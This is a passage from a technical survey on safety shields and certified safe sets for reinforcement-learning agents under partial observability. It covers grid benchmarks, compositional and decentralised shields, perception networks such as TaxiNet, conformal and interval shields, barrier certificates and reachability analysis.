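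Carr and colleagues used six grid problems. In Obstacle, a robot whose moves vary in length crosses a maze of traps and can tell only whether it is in a trap or at the exit. In Refuel, a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery has to reach the far corner without running out of energy. In Evade, the agent has to escape a faster robot. In Avoid, it has to keep away from patrols, and in Intercept, it has to catch a robot before that robot leaves. In Rocks, it has to collect valuable rocks without picking up dangerous ones. The models had between 37 and 5,976 states, and Carr and colleagues computed each shield in under three minutes.

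The experiments used five learning algorithms: DQN, DDQN, PPO, a discrete version of SAC with recurrent memory, and REINFORCE. The next table shows the number of unsafe episodes for REINFORCE, averaged over the six problems. Training lasted 5,000 episodes.

| Setting | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
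| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, 63 per cent of the training episodes ended in a violation. The shielded agent had no violations, but this follows from the theorem, so it mainly confirms that the software works. The shield's effect on learning is more informative, because it does not follow from a theorem.

Shielded agents usually learned faster, because an agent that crashes early seldom reaches the reward at the end. In Obstacle, a random agent without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average, while a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. Even with a shield, DQN and DDQN had trouble finding the best policy.

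Giving an agent the shield's information helped less than restricting its actions. Carr and colleagues gave one agent in Obstacle the observation, the support and the shield's list of permitted actions, but let it ignore the list. It did much worse than a shielded agent that received only the observation. In another example, an unshielded DQN agent could not tell which of several cells it was in. It estimated the value of going south at 784 and west at 733, because south was clearly better from most of the cells. It went south and soon hit a trap. An agent that maximises average reward will accept such a risk if the action does well enough from the other possible states.

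The shield made little difference in Evade, where it rarely blocks an action and collisions are unlikely even without it. A random agent reached the goal in about 1 per cent of episodes without the shield and 8 per cent with it. The shielded agent would reach the goal with probability one if episodes had no step limit, but these were limited to 350 steps.

In Refuel, the shield can even reduce performance. It sends the rover back to recharge whenever continuing might leave it stranded, so the rover may need several attempts before its moves happen to carry it far enough. In episodes of fewer than 13 steps, an unshielded agent did better because it took the risk and often succeeded. This advantage disappeared in longer episodes.

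### Removing the shield after training

A designer may want to remove the shield once the agent has learned to behave well, because the shield blocks too many actions or because the network is easier to analyse without it. Carr and colleagues kept it on for the first 1,000 episodes. In one version they then switched it off, and in the other they applied it with a probability that fell gradually from one to zero.

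The sudden change led to many violations because the agent had never experienced the consequences of the blocked actions. With the gradual change, it experienced them occasionally and learned to avoid them, and its rewards stayed close to those of the permanently shielded agent. After training, only five episodes were unsafe. If that count also covers 5,000 episodes, as the table's caption suggests, the rate is about 0.1 per cent. This is good for a learned policy, but it is an experimental average, and the almost-sure guarantee no longer holds once the shield can be off.

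### The two doors under a shield

In the two-door problem, both tiger positions stay in the support no matter how many growls the agent hears. If the agent has to reach the prize, this support is not winning, and no winning region includes the start. If it only has to avoid the tiger, the support is winning because the agent can listen forever, and the shield permits only listening.

More evidence doesn't change this. After ten more growls from the left than from the right, the probability that the tiger is on the right is about 1 in 34 million, but the shield still blocks the right-hand door. It would do the same if listening were 99.9999 per cent reliable. In the variant by Belly and colleagues, where some signals are certain, the shield permits the correct door as soon as such a signal removes one of the tiger's two possible positions from the support.

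The shield is conservative because it must keep the risk at zero, which no less restrictive shield could do. Almost-sure shields suit problems where observations rule out states, as when a robot looks at a cell and finds it empty. If a sensor can produce any reading in any state, its readings rule out nothing, however rare its errors are. The designer could make the shield more permissive by leaving very rare errors out of the model, but the guarantee would then fail whenever one occurred.

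A threshold shield could permit opening a door once the belief that it is safe reaches 0.95. In the one-shot problem, this limits the risk over the whole run to 5 per cent, because the agent opens only one door. But this shield needs exact probabilities, because the lead needed to justify opening a door depends on how reliable listening is.

If the agent can take several risks, the shield also has to limit their combined risk. Heck and colleagues prove that once some risk is acceptable, no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged, even when states are visible. In their example, the risk limit is 0.5 and chance sends the agent to one of two states, each of which offers a fatal action. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states stays within the limit, while a policy that takes it in both is certain to fail. The shield has no information about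 what the policy would have done in the other state, so it has to block the fatal action in at least one of them. This interferes with the policy that takes the fatal action only in that state, even though that policy is safe.

### Shields for planners and shields in parts

Shields also work with planners that choose one action at a time. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) combines almost-sure shields with POMCP, which simulates possible futures before each action. POMCP can handle much larger problems than the algorithm that computes the shield, so the paper also introduces factored shields, which cover parts of the problem separately. The paper reports that its shields kept the agent safe with little effect on planning time. A shield is sound only if the support it uses includes every possible state. POMCP represents the belief by sampled states, and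 a shield that relied on these samples could miss an unlikely but dangerous state.

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the model into overlapping submodels, such as the four quarters of a grid. Each submodel also includes the states just across its border, where its responsibility ends. The algorithm by Junges and colleagues computes a sub-shield for each submodel. While the agent runs, each sub-shield receives the possible states in its own area, and the agent may take only the actions that every sub-shield permits.

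| Problem | States | One shield, seconds | Sub-shields, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 |
| Refuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 | 150 |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 213 |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 |

The time limit was 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu claim to handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods. However, the largest model whose size they give has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest one that a single shield could handle. They also solved a 16 × 16 version of Evade in 9,601 seconds, but they don't give its number of states.

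Sub-shields modestly reduced success during training, from 90 per cent of runs with a single shield to 75 per cent. After training, both reached 95 per cent, and neither had any violations. The unshielded baseline is less convincing because its counts of 3,153 and 1,023 violations are identical to those in the 2023 study, although the new experiments use four problems instead of six.

The sub-shields together remain sound for avoidance, because any state that could follow a permitted action belongs to at least one submodel, whose sub-shield would have blocked the action if that state were bad. But the proof does not show that the agent will always have a permitted action. A sub-shield may let the agent cross the border between two submodels into a cell that is safe in itself but from which every move risks a trap. The sub-shield on the other side would then block every action.

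The theorem also does not guarantee that the agent reaches the goal. In the two-door problem, suppose one submodel covers the tiger being on the left and the other covers it being on the right. The first sub-shield permits listening and opening the right door, and the second permits listening and opening the left door. Both permit only listening, so the agent listens forever, even though each sub-shield alone allows a route to the prize. A computation on the whole model would have shown at the outset that no winning policy exists.

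### Several agents without communication

When several agents act at once, the safety of one agent's action depends on what the others do. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) presents a tool that computes a separate shield for each agent when the agents cannot communicate. A designer first writes a short program that specifies which states may come next. From this program, the tool builds a global shield for joint actions, then derives a local shield for each agent that tracks every situation consistent with that agent's own observations.

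The global shield has to turn a set of safe joint actions into independent choices. Suppose two robots stand next to the same free cell, and each can enter it or wait. They are safe unless both enter. Since the robots can't coordinate, the shield has to let one choose freely and make the other wait. Each local shield then permits only actions that are acceptable in every situation its agent considers possible, which restricts the agents further.

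Memory can make up for some of the missing information. In one example, two agents see nothing, so a shield based only on the current observation cannot help them. The designer's program prescribes a sequence of safe positions, and the local shields follow it step by step. The model checker PRISM confirmed that the two agents never collide and always have a permitted action.

Yang and Yoshida also tested randomly acting agents on small grids. On a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles and seven free cells, two unshielded agents collided in 73 per cent of runs. Shielded agents never collided, but the most cautious shield often kept them from moving, and both reached their targets in only about 5 per cent of runs. A more permissive shield raised this to 93 per cent when the agents could see two cells away.

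With three agents that could see only one cell away, the permissive shield ran out of safe actions in 41 per cent of runs, and all three agents reached their targets in 26 per cent. Letting the agents see two cells away reduced these failures to 2 per cent and raised the success rate to 53 per cent. The figure of zero collisions has to be read together with the failures, because the shield gives no guarantee once it has run out of safe actions.

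Soundness is also less automatic than with a single agent. If an agent considers it possible, but not certain, that the global shield's program has already failed, its local shield ignores that possibility when determining which actions to permit. The guarantee for a particular problem then depends on PRISM, which can compute the highest probability of a collision under any policies the agents might follow. Local shields are also hard to scale. Each one tracks sets of situations, and each situation can itself contain a set of states, so in the worst case the shield's size grows doubly exponentially with the number of states.

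## Guarantees when a neural network does the perceiving

A shield needs a model of which observations each state can produce. An engineer can write one for a simple sensor, but not for a camera whose pictures go through a neural network. TaxiNet, for example, is a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. It takes a colour picture of 360 × 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. The aircraft's movements are fairly easy to model, but nobody has an equation that turns its position into a picture, including the effects of light and weather. The network's estimates are also sometimes wrong.

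Researchers have brought perception networks into formal models in three ways. They analyse the network's mathematics, they measure its error rates and use those as observation probabilities, or they make it return a set of possible states instead of a single estimate.

### Analysing the network

*Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as a known function. A classifier with ReLU activations is piecewise linear, so it divides its input space into finitely many polyhedra and gives the same answer everywhere inside each one. An algorithm finds them exactly by working backwards through the layers. In one example, a car looks for a parking spot in a square, and a network with 14 hidden neurons converts the car's coordinates into one of 16 grid cells. The network divides the square into 62 polygons. When it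 returns a cell, the agent can work out exactly which polygons the car might be in, including any where the network is wrong. The model therefore includes every error the network makes, so nobody has to estimate error rates.

The agent still doesn't know where in those polygons the car is, so it needs a belief over continuous positions. Yan and colleagues represent this belief by weighted points or by regions with uniform density. Their planner extends the α-vectors used for finite POMDPs by storing one value per polygon instead of one per state, and it splits the polygons further as it runs. It returns a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable value.

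This value is a discounted reward, not a probability of staying safe. With a reward of 1,000 for parking and an equal penalty for hitting the obstacle, the computed strategy could drive through the obstacle. Raising the penalty to 5,000 made all the plotted paths avoid it.

The method is exact, but the networks in these experiments are tiny and take only coordinates or a few flight variables as input. A TaxiNet picture has 216,000 numbers, and the analysis would also need the missing equation that maps positions to pictures. The motion has to be simple too. Yan and colleagues handle an aircraft system that avoids collisions by climbing or descending, but they note that the nonlinear motion in a horizontal version would bend the polyhedra, so the representation would no longer be finite.

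### Error rates from a confusion matrix

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replace the camera and the network together with a table of probabilities. They run TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled pictures and count how often it gives each answer for each true state. These counts form a confusion matrix, and dividing each row by its total gives the observation probabilities. For the aircraft's heading, they are:

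| True heading | Pictures | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 0.675 | 0.304 | 0.021 |
| Left | 2,101 | 0.043 | 0.957 | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 0.377 | 0.107 | 0.516 |

A second matrix covers the distance from the centreline, in five bands. Combined with a simple model of the aircraft's motion and a controller that reacts to the latest reading, the two matrices give a Markov chain. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline but points to the right. The network reads its position correctly with probability 0.842 and mistakes its heading for left with probability 0.107. These readings are independent in the model, so both happen with probability 0.09. The controller then turns further right, and the heading exceeds the safe limit of 35 degrees.

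The size of this model depends on how many answers the network can give, not on how many weights it has, so the network can become much more complex without making verification harder. The model checker PRISM analysed 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. However, the result depends on the test pictures, which Păsăreanu and colleagues assume are independent samples from the distribution the aircraft will meet in operation. They also assume that this distribution never changes.

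They also add a runtime check that uses the activity of certain neurons to reject pictures the network is likely to misread. About 82 per cent of the pictures pass, and among these the accuracy for heading rises from 70 to 76 per cent. When the check rejects a picture, the system takes another. The check lowers the computed probability of failure, but the model treats each new picture as an independent draw, even though a second picture taken from the same spot a moment later will often have the same glare or shadow.

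The error rates are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the final result. This calculation got no further than four steps in two hours. They also left out any error that did not occur in the data, such as a left heading read as right.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 0.95. It works with any classifier that assigns probabilities to its answers, however inaccurate those probabilities are.

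In the simplest version, an engineer sets aside n labelled pictures that played no part in training. Each picture gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true answer, so a high score means that the network considered the truth unlikely. The engineer sorts the scores and takes as the threshold q the one in position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the smallest and rounding up, where α is the permitted error rate. For a new picture, the set contains every answer to which the network assigns a probability of at least 1 − q.

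With 825 calibration pictures and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 785th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.2. For a new picture with probabilities of 0.60 for left, 0.37 for straight and 0.03 for right, the set contains left and straight. If the network gives left 0.95, the set contains only left.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, its score is equally likely to have any of the 826 ranks among all the scores. The set contains the true answer when the new score is among the lowest 785, which happens with probability at least 785/826, or just over 0.95.

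This argument depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration pictures and the new picture would be equally probable in any order. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are exchangeable. The guarantee is an average over all pictures, so the sets could contain the truth 99 per cent of the time near the centreline but far less often at the edge of the taxiway, where a mistake is most dangerous.

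### The conformal shield

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines these sets with an ordinary shield, one designed for an agent that sees the true state. For each state s and action a, PRISM computes σ(s, a), the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within n steps after taking a, assuming the agent sees the true state from then on. The ordinary shield permits a if σ(s, a) is at most λ.

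While the agent runs, the conformal shield permits only the actions that the ordinary shield permits in every state in the network's predicted set. Suppose the set contains one state in which the aircraft points left and another in which it points right. Turning left may be unsafe in the first and turning right in the second, which leaves only going straight. Close to the edge of the taxiway, going straight may be unsafe as well. The shield then permits no action and the agent is stuck, so a real system could stop or call a human operator.

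Scarbro and colleagues prove a finite-horizon guarantee for the ordinary shield. If the agent starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, it reaches a bad state within n′ steps with probability at most

1 − (1 − λ)^n′.

With λ = 0.1 and 20 steps, this bound is 0.88, so it guarantees very little. The bound doesn't depend on the lookahead n, although a longer lookahead may help in a particular system.

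More importantly, the theorem applies only to an agent that sees the true state. For an agent with a camera, Scarbro and colleagues would like to guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − α, a permitted action would satisfy the limit λ in the true state, assuming perfect perception from then on. They leave the proof of this weaker guarantee to future work, along with any bound on the whole run, so the conformal shield has no safety theorem for the camera-based agents it was designed for.

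Their experiments use a simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. They took 5,500 pictures from random positions on a taxiway and kept 825 (15 per cent) for calibration. The robot has 15 possible states and three actions. PRISM computed the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and completing the run for up to 30 steps, with coverage levels of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.995. The baseline combined the ordinary shield with the network's single best answer, and it never got stuck in this model.

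Conformal sets generally made failure less likely, and with a coverage of 0.95 the robot also completed more runs than the baseline. At higher coverage levels the sets grew, the shield more often had no action left to allow, and the robot completed fewer runs. The shield needs no model of the network's errors, but evaluating it in PRISM required one, a confusion matrix from true states to predicted sets.

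### How a controller changes its own data

The obstacle to proving a theorem is that the pictures used to build the shield may not be exchangeable with those the robot takes once the shield is in use. The controller's actions determine where the robot goes, and therefore which pictures it takes. Adding a shield changes those actions, so the robot may go to places that were rare in the original pictures, even if those pictures were perfectly representative of what it saw without the shield.

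TaxiNet's confusion matrix for distance shows how large this effect can be. The network identifies the correct band in 84 per cent of pictures taken on the centreline, but in only 25 per cent at the far left and 36 per cent at the far right. Most of the pictures come from the middle, so overall accuracy is 62 per cent. If a new controller spent equal time in all five bands, accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, even though the network's error rates in each band had not changed. A conformal threshold calibrated on the original mix of pictures could then miss the true state more often than its guarantee allows.

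In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) call this control-based shift. They distinguish it from deployment shift, in which the error rates for individual states change, for example because it gets dark. Scarbro and colleagues suggest dealing with control-based shift by collecting new pictures with the shielded robot, recalibrating and repeating, but they have not tested whether this works. Scarbro and Mangal acknowledge that there are also conformal methods that correct for some kinds of shift.

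Their own method estimates separate error rates for each state, as a confusion matrix does. These rates don't depend on how often the agent visits each state, provided the states are detailed enough. But if a state is a band several metres wide and a new controller keeps the aircraft near the band's border, where the network makes more mistakes, the error rate for that state rises.

### Beliefs with uncertain error rates

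Scarbro and Mangal model the agent as an interval POMDP, in which transition probabilities are exact but each observation probability may lie anywhere in an interval. They compute the intervals from labelled data with the Clopper–Pearson method, which is valid for any sample size. If the network gave an answer k times in n pictures, the lower end of the interval at confidence level 1 − α is the rate at which k or more such answers would occur with probability α/2, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would occur with the same probability. TaxiNet classified none of the 2,101 left headings as right, but the 95 per cent interval for this error extends from zero to 0.18 per cent, so the shield still allows for it.

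All the intervals have to contain the true rates at the same time. Scarbro and Mangal limit the probability that any interval fails by adding up the individual failure probabilities. Their TaxiNet model has 16 states and 16 observations, which makes 256 intervals. For an overall confidence of 95 per cent, each interval may fail with a probability of only about 0.0002, which makes it considerably wider than a single 95 per cent interval.

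In the two-door problem, suppose the agent knows only that listening is between 80 and 90 per cent reliable. About 200 recorded growls, 85 per cent of them correct, would give roughly this interval. If both of the first two growls come from the left, the belief that the tiger is there lies between

0.80² / (0.80² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.941 and 0.90² / (0.90² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.988.

An agent that used the single estimate of 0.85 would compute a belief of 0.9698 and open the right-hand door, because that exceeds the threshold of 0.95. The interval shield uses the lowest possible belief, 0.941, and blocks the door. A third growl from the left raises the lowest belief to 0.985, so the shield then lets the agent open it.

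The shield also lets the error rates vary within their intervals from one step to the next, which matters only when the growls conflict. With a constant reliability, one growl from each side returns the belief to 0.5. If the reliability can vary, the belief in "left" can be as low as 0.31, if the left growl was 80 per cent reliable and the right one 90 per cent, or as high as 0.69 in the opposite case. Three more growls from the left then raise the lowest belief to only 0.966. After two conflicting pairs they would raise it to only 0.927, which is too low, so a lead of three growls is no longer always enough.

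Scarbro and Mangal accept this extra caution because it makes the guarantee hold even if the error rates vary within the intervals. It also lets the shield update a summary at each step without reprocessing the whole history.

### Tracking the beliefs with linear programs

With more than two states, the exact set of possible beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store. It can stop being convex, and the number of its corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The shield therefore tracks a larger but simpler set, called an envelope, defined by a lower and an upper bound on the belief in each state.

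The envelope goes through the usual belief update. The first step, y(s′) = Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), is linear in b. The second is u(s) = w(s) y(s), where w(s) is the probability of the observation in state s. Both factors are now uncertain, and a product of two unknowns isn't linear. The shield replaces it with four linear inequalities known as a McCormick relaxation. If y is at least L and w is at least w⁻, for example, then (y − L)(w − w⁻) cannot be negative, so

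u ≥ w⁻y + Lw − Lw⁻.

The other three inequalities follow in the same way from the remaining combinations of bounds. Every actual product satisfies all four, but some other values do too, so the envelope can be larger than necessary.

The last step, b′(s) = u(s) / Σ u, isn't linear either, but multiplying all the variables by a common factor so that Σ u is constant removes the division. For each state, one linear program then finds the largest possible value of b′(s) and another finds the smallest, and these values are the bounds of the next envelope.

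The shield uses a list, for each state, of the actions that would be safe if the agent could see the state. In the guarantee below, an action is on the list for a state if it keeps the agent inside a chosen safe set with probability at least γ. The score of an action at a given belief is the total probability of the states in which the action is on the list. A further linear program finds the action's lowest score in the envelope, and the shield admits the action if this score is at least β. Because the envelope contains every possible belief, the shield never admits an action that scores below β at one of them. It may block an action that scores at least β at all of them, because the envelope can also contain beliefs that are not possible.

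Under the resulting theorem, an agent that starts in the safe set and takes only admitted actions stays there for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. This bound holds with confidence at least 1 − α over the labelled data, where α is the total failure probability of all the intervals. Scarbro and Mangal have γ = 1 in all their benchmarks, so with β = 0.95 the bound is 0.358 for 20 steps.

### Results on four benchmarks

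Scarbro and Mangal tested the shield on four problems. TaxiNet uses the real confusion data. Obstacle and Refuel are modified versions of problems from the shielding study by Carr and colleagues, and their intervals come from artificial noise, not from data. Obstacle has 50 states and three observations. Refuel has 344 states and 29 observations, and they made it harder by hiding whether the agent has crashed or run out of fuel. CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, has 82 states and 82 observations.

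The same kind of learned controller proposes the actions in every test. If the shield rejects a proposal, the agent takes a random action that the shield allows, and if there is none, the run counts as stuck. The table compares the envelope with four other shields. One samples up to 500 possible beliefs, one tracks a single belief using point estimates of the error rates, one considers only the current observation, and the support-based shield ignores probabilities. The table shows the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck or finished safely, with error rates drawn at random from the intervals. Each shield that has a threshold uses the threshold that gave it the fewest failures.

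| Shield | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | not feasible | not feasible |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
| Current observation | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
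| Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | not feasible |

The support-based shield was almost useless on Obstacle and on TaxiNet, where it found no winning support. On CartPole, where one observation nearly identifies the state, all the shields that could run did about equally well.

The envelope failed less often than the single belief on TaxiNet and Obstacle, but on Obstacle it got stuck in four out of five runs. Its advantage on TaxiNet is also less certain than it looks in the table. Each figure comes from 200 runs, and the envelope's best result came at a threshold of 0.90. At the stricter threshold of 0.95, it failed in 34 per cent of runs, close to the single belief's 35.5 per cent. In a separate TaxiNet test that varied the interval width, under adversarial error rates, the envelope at its best setting failed in 27 per cent of runs and completed 53.5 per cent safely.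 The single belief failed in 29.5 per cent and completed 70 per cent safely.

In the adversarial tests, an optimiser searched the intervals for fixed error rates that caused as many failures as possible. On TaxiNet, the envelope failed in 27 per cent of runs and the single belief in 37.5 per cent. The optimiser targeted the envelope wherever the envelope could run, and Scarbro and Mangal reused the same error rates for the other shields. Those shields might do worse against error rates chosen to make them fail.

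Simpler shields often complete more runs. With a suitable threshold, the single-belief shield completed 63 per cent of TaxiNet runs. On Refuel, the shield that considers only the current observation completed 97 per cent of runs and failed in 3 per cent, while the single-belief shield completed at most 62 per cent.

Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shields with the conformal shield, using data from the earlier simulated robot. At a coverage of 0.995, the conformal shield failed in 12.5 per cent of runs but got stuck in 85.5 per cent. At 0.95 it never got stuck but failed in 75 per cent. The envelope failed in 32 per cent and got stuck in 46 per cent. The conformal shield uses only the current picture, so it cannot rule out states based on earlier ones. The experiment assumed no distribution shift, so it doesn't test whether exchangeability holds.

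On TaxiNet, the envelope took 83 milliseconds per step, the sampled beliefs took 21, and the single belief took about 0.01. The envelope was already too slow to use at 82 states. The sampling version handled all four problems, but the theorem does not cover it. Its samples all lie inside the set of possible beliefs and may miss the worst one, so it can allow an action whose true score is below β. On TaxiNet, the lowest score in the envelope was on average about 0.05 below the lowest score among the samples, partly because the envelope is too large and partly because the samples missed some beliefs.

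### When the error rates themselves change

The intervals give only limited protection against deployment shift, although Scarbro and Mangal describe them as a safeguard against it. They measure how far an estimate may be off because the sample was small, so they shrink as the sample grows. A million pictures taken in sunshine would give very narrow intervals, but the error rates at night could lie outside them.

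Conditions that last for a whole run cause a related problem. On a real taxiway, a dark picture usually follows another dark picture, but using a single confusion matrix for all the TaxiNet pictures would mean assuming that the light changes at random from step to step. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides the pictures into bright and dark ones and builds a matrix for each.

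The two-door problem shows why this matters for an agent that accumulates evidence. Suppose listening is 95 per cent reliable on calm nights and 65 per cent on windy ones, and that both are equally common. The average is 80 per cent, which is inside the interval used above, so the shield lets the agent open the other door after three growls from the same side. It calculates a probability of at least 0.985 that the door is safe, but on a windy night the true probability is 0.865. Separate error rates for calm and windy nights would correct this, but only if someone had recorded growls in both conditions and the agent took the wind into account.

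## Learned safe sets over beliefs, certified by sampling

The interval shield by Scarbro and Mangal was already too slow for a model with 82 states. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a model of a car has infinitely many states, and no algorithm can check them one by one. Control theorists instead look for a single function whose values prove that a system cannot get from a safe start to a failure. They can compute this function for small problems, but for larger ones they train a neural network to approximate it and then test the result.

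### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function of this kind. *Control Theory Meets POMDPs* (Ahmadi, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) defines one over the beliefs of a POMDP. A belief is unsafe if the total probability it gives the bad states is above a limit λ. The certificate B(t, b) must be negative at every initial belief and positive at every unsafe belief at a chosen later step τ. It must also never rise from one step to the next, whatever the agent does or observes. A value that starts below zero and never rises cannot become positive, so the certificate proves, without enumerating histories, that the agent cannot have an unsafe belief at step τ.

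Requiring this for every observation is strict. Suppose the agent in the two-door problem sees the tiger when it opens the wrong door, so its belief in the bad state becomes one. Then, for any λ below one, a controller that may open the wrong door by step τ has no such certificate, even if it does so in only 3% of runs.

A weaker condition is enough to bound the probability of failure. The value may rise after some observations, as long as it doesn't rise on average. Treat every bad state as permanent, so that an agent that has failed stays failed. Let B(b) be at least the total probability that b gives to the bad states, and for the action a that the controller takes at b, let

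Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) B(b′) ≤ B(b),

where b′ is the belief after observation o. If b₀ is the initial belief and bₜ the belief after t steps, then

Pr(failure within t steps) ≤ E[B(bₜ)] ≤ B(b₀).

The first inequality holds because a correctly computed belief, averaged over all possible observations, gives the true probability of being in a bad state. The second holds because none of the t steps raises the average. The final bound doesn't depend on t, so it holds for a run of any length.

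For the controller that waits for a lead of two growls, let B be 0.0302 while the agent is still listening, 1 after it meets the tiger and 0 after it finds the prize. Listening leaves B unchanged. Opening a door that hides the prize with probability 0.9698 gives an average of 0.0302 × 1 + 0.9698 × 0 = 0.0302, so B doesn't rise on average there either. This proves that the agent meets the tiger with probability at most 0.0302, which is the exact figure from model checking. If the average could rise by c at each step, the bound would grow with the length of the run, reaching B(b₀) + ct after t steps.

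### Searching for a certificate with sums of squares

Finding a certificate is harder than checking one. Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the certificate is a polynomial of a chosen degree and use an optimiser to find its coefficients. The belief update divides one linear function of the belief by another, so multiplying each condition by a power of the denominator leaves a polynomial that must never be negative. This is hard to check in general, but it is enough to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, which can't be negative. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y². A semidefinite program, which optimises over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, can search for such a sum.

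The matrices soon become too large. For a certificate of degree d, the condition that the value never rises has degree up to 2d, and its matrix can need a row for every product of up to d belief variables. With d = 4, the matrix can need 1,001 rows for 10 states, 10,626 for 20 states and about 4.6 million for 100 states. The program also has one such condition for every combination of action and observation.

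Ahmadi and colleagues suggest computing a separate certificate for each action and combining the results. However, their theorem requires each certificate to satisfy the conditions for all the actions, so any one of them would be a complete certificate, and splitting up the search does not make it smaller. Their examples are advertisement scheduling and machine teaching, which are very different from the continuous motion of a robot.

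### The safety value function

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes a suitable function from the system's dynamics, so nobody has to guess its form. It starts from a safety margin g(x), such as the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle, which is negative when the robot has failed. The safety value function V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot acts as well as possible and everything else acts as badly as possible. It satisfies the recursion

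V(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over o of V(f(x, u, o)) },

where u is the robot's action, o is the action of an opponent such as another driver, and f gives the next state. The safe set consists of the states where V is at least zero.

Suppose a car is d metres from a wall and moves v metres per step. Full braking reduces v by one after each step. From 5 metres at a speed of 3, the braking car moves to 2 metres, then to 0, and then hits the wall with a margin of −1. Its present margin is 5 but its value is −1, because braking now is too late. From 6 metres at the same speed, it would stop exactly at the wall, so the value there is 0.

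A safety filter can use V directly. It lets the robot's usual controller act if the next state's value is at least δ, a small number the designer chooses. Otherwise, it takes the action that maximises V.

The usual way to compute V is to put a grid over the state space and apply the recursion until the values stop changing. With 50 points per dimension, the grid has about 300 million points in five dimensions and about 4 × 10³⁰ in 18. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) puts the practical limit at seven dimensions.

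### Adding the belief to the state

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this recursion to a robot that is uncertain about another person. In the main example, a car approaches someone crossing the road. The car can see where the person is but doesn't know whether they are a pedestrian or a Segway rider. In the model, a pedestrian crosses at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, while a Segway rider can reach 8 metres per second in one direction. A filter that ignores what the car learns has to allow for both types throughout the encounter.

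Their filter treats the physical state x and the belief b over types as one state z = (x, b). The recursion becomes

V(z) = min { g(x), max over u of min over o in Û(z) of V(F(z, u, o)) },

where F updates both the motion and the belief. The set Û(z) contains the actions of every type to which the belief gives a probability of at least ε. With ε = 0.2, the filter stops allowing for a Segway's speed once its probability falls below 0.2 and allows for it again if the probability recovers. The recursion takes these future changes into account because the belief is part of the state.

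The calculation allows the opponent to be deceptive. For example, a Segway rider can move slowly to keep the car unsure of the rider's type, then speed up when a collision is hard to avoid. The car can also choose actions that force the opponent to reveal its type. But the guarantee depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, which requires every action of the opponent to fit at least one type that the car currently assigns a probability of at least ε. A real rider could violate this hypothesis by moving slowly for long enough and then accelerating.

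They first tested a simplified five-dimensional version, small enough to solve on a grid. The table shows the failure rates and average completion times over 1,000 runs. In the second pair of columns, the person could also act like types with a probability as low as 0.05, which violates the hypothesis.

| Method | Failures | Seconds | Failures, hypothesis violated | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
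| Trust the most likely type | 11% | 4.49 | 16.4% | 4.54 |
| Ignore types that are unlikely now | 3.1% | 5.20 | 3.7% | 5.13 |
| Allow for every type throughout | 0% | 6.27 | 0% | 6.26 |
| Belief-space filter | 0% | 4.73 | 3.3% | 4.81 |

Accounting for learning saved about a second and a half per crossing, but it made safety depend on the car's inference. The method that always allowed for both types never failed in either test.

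### From a grid to a neural network

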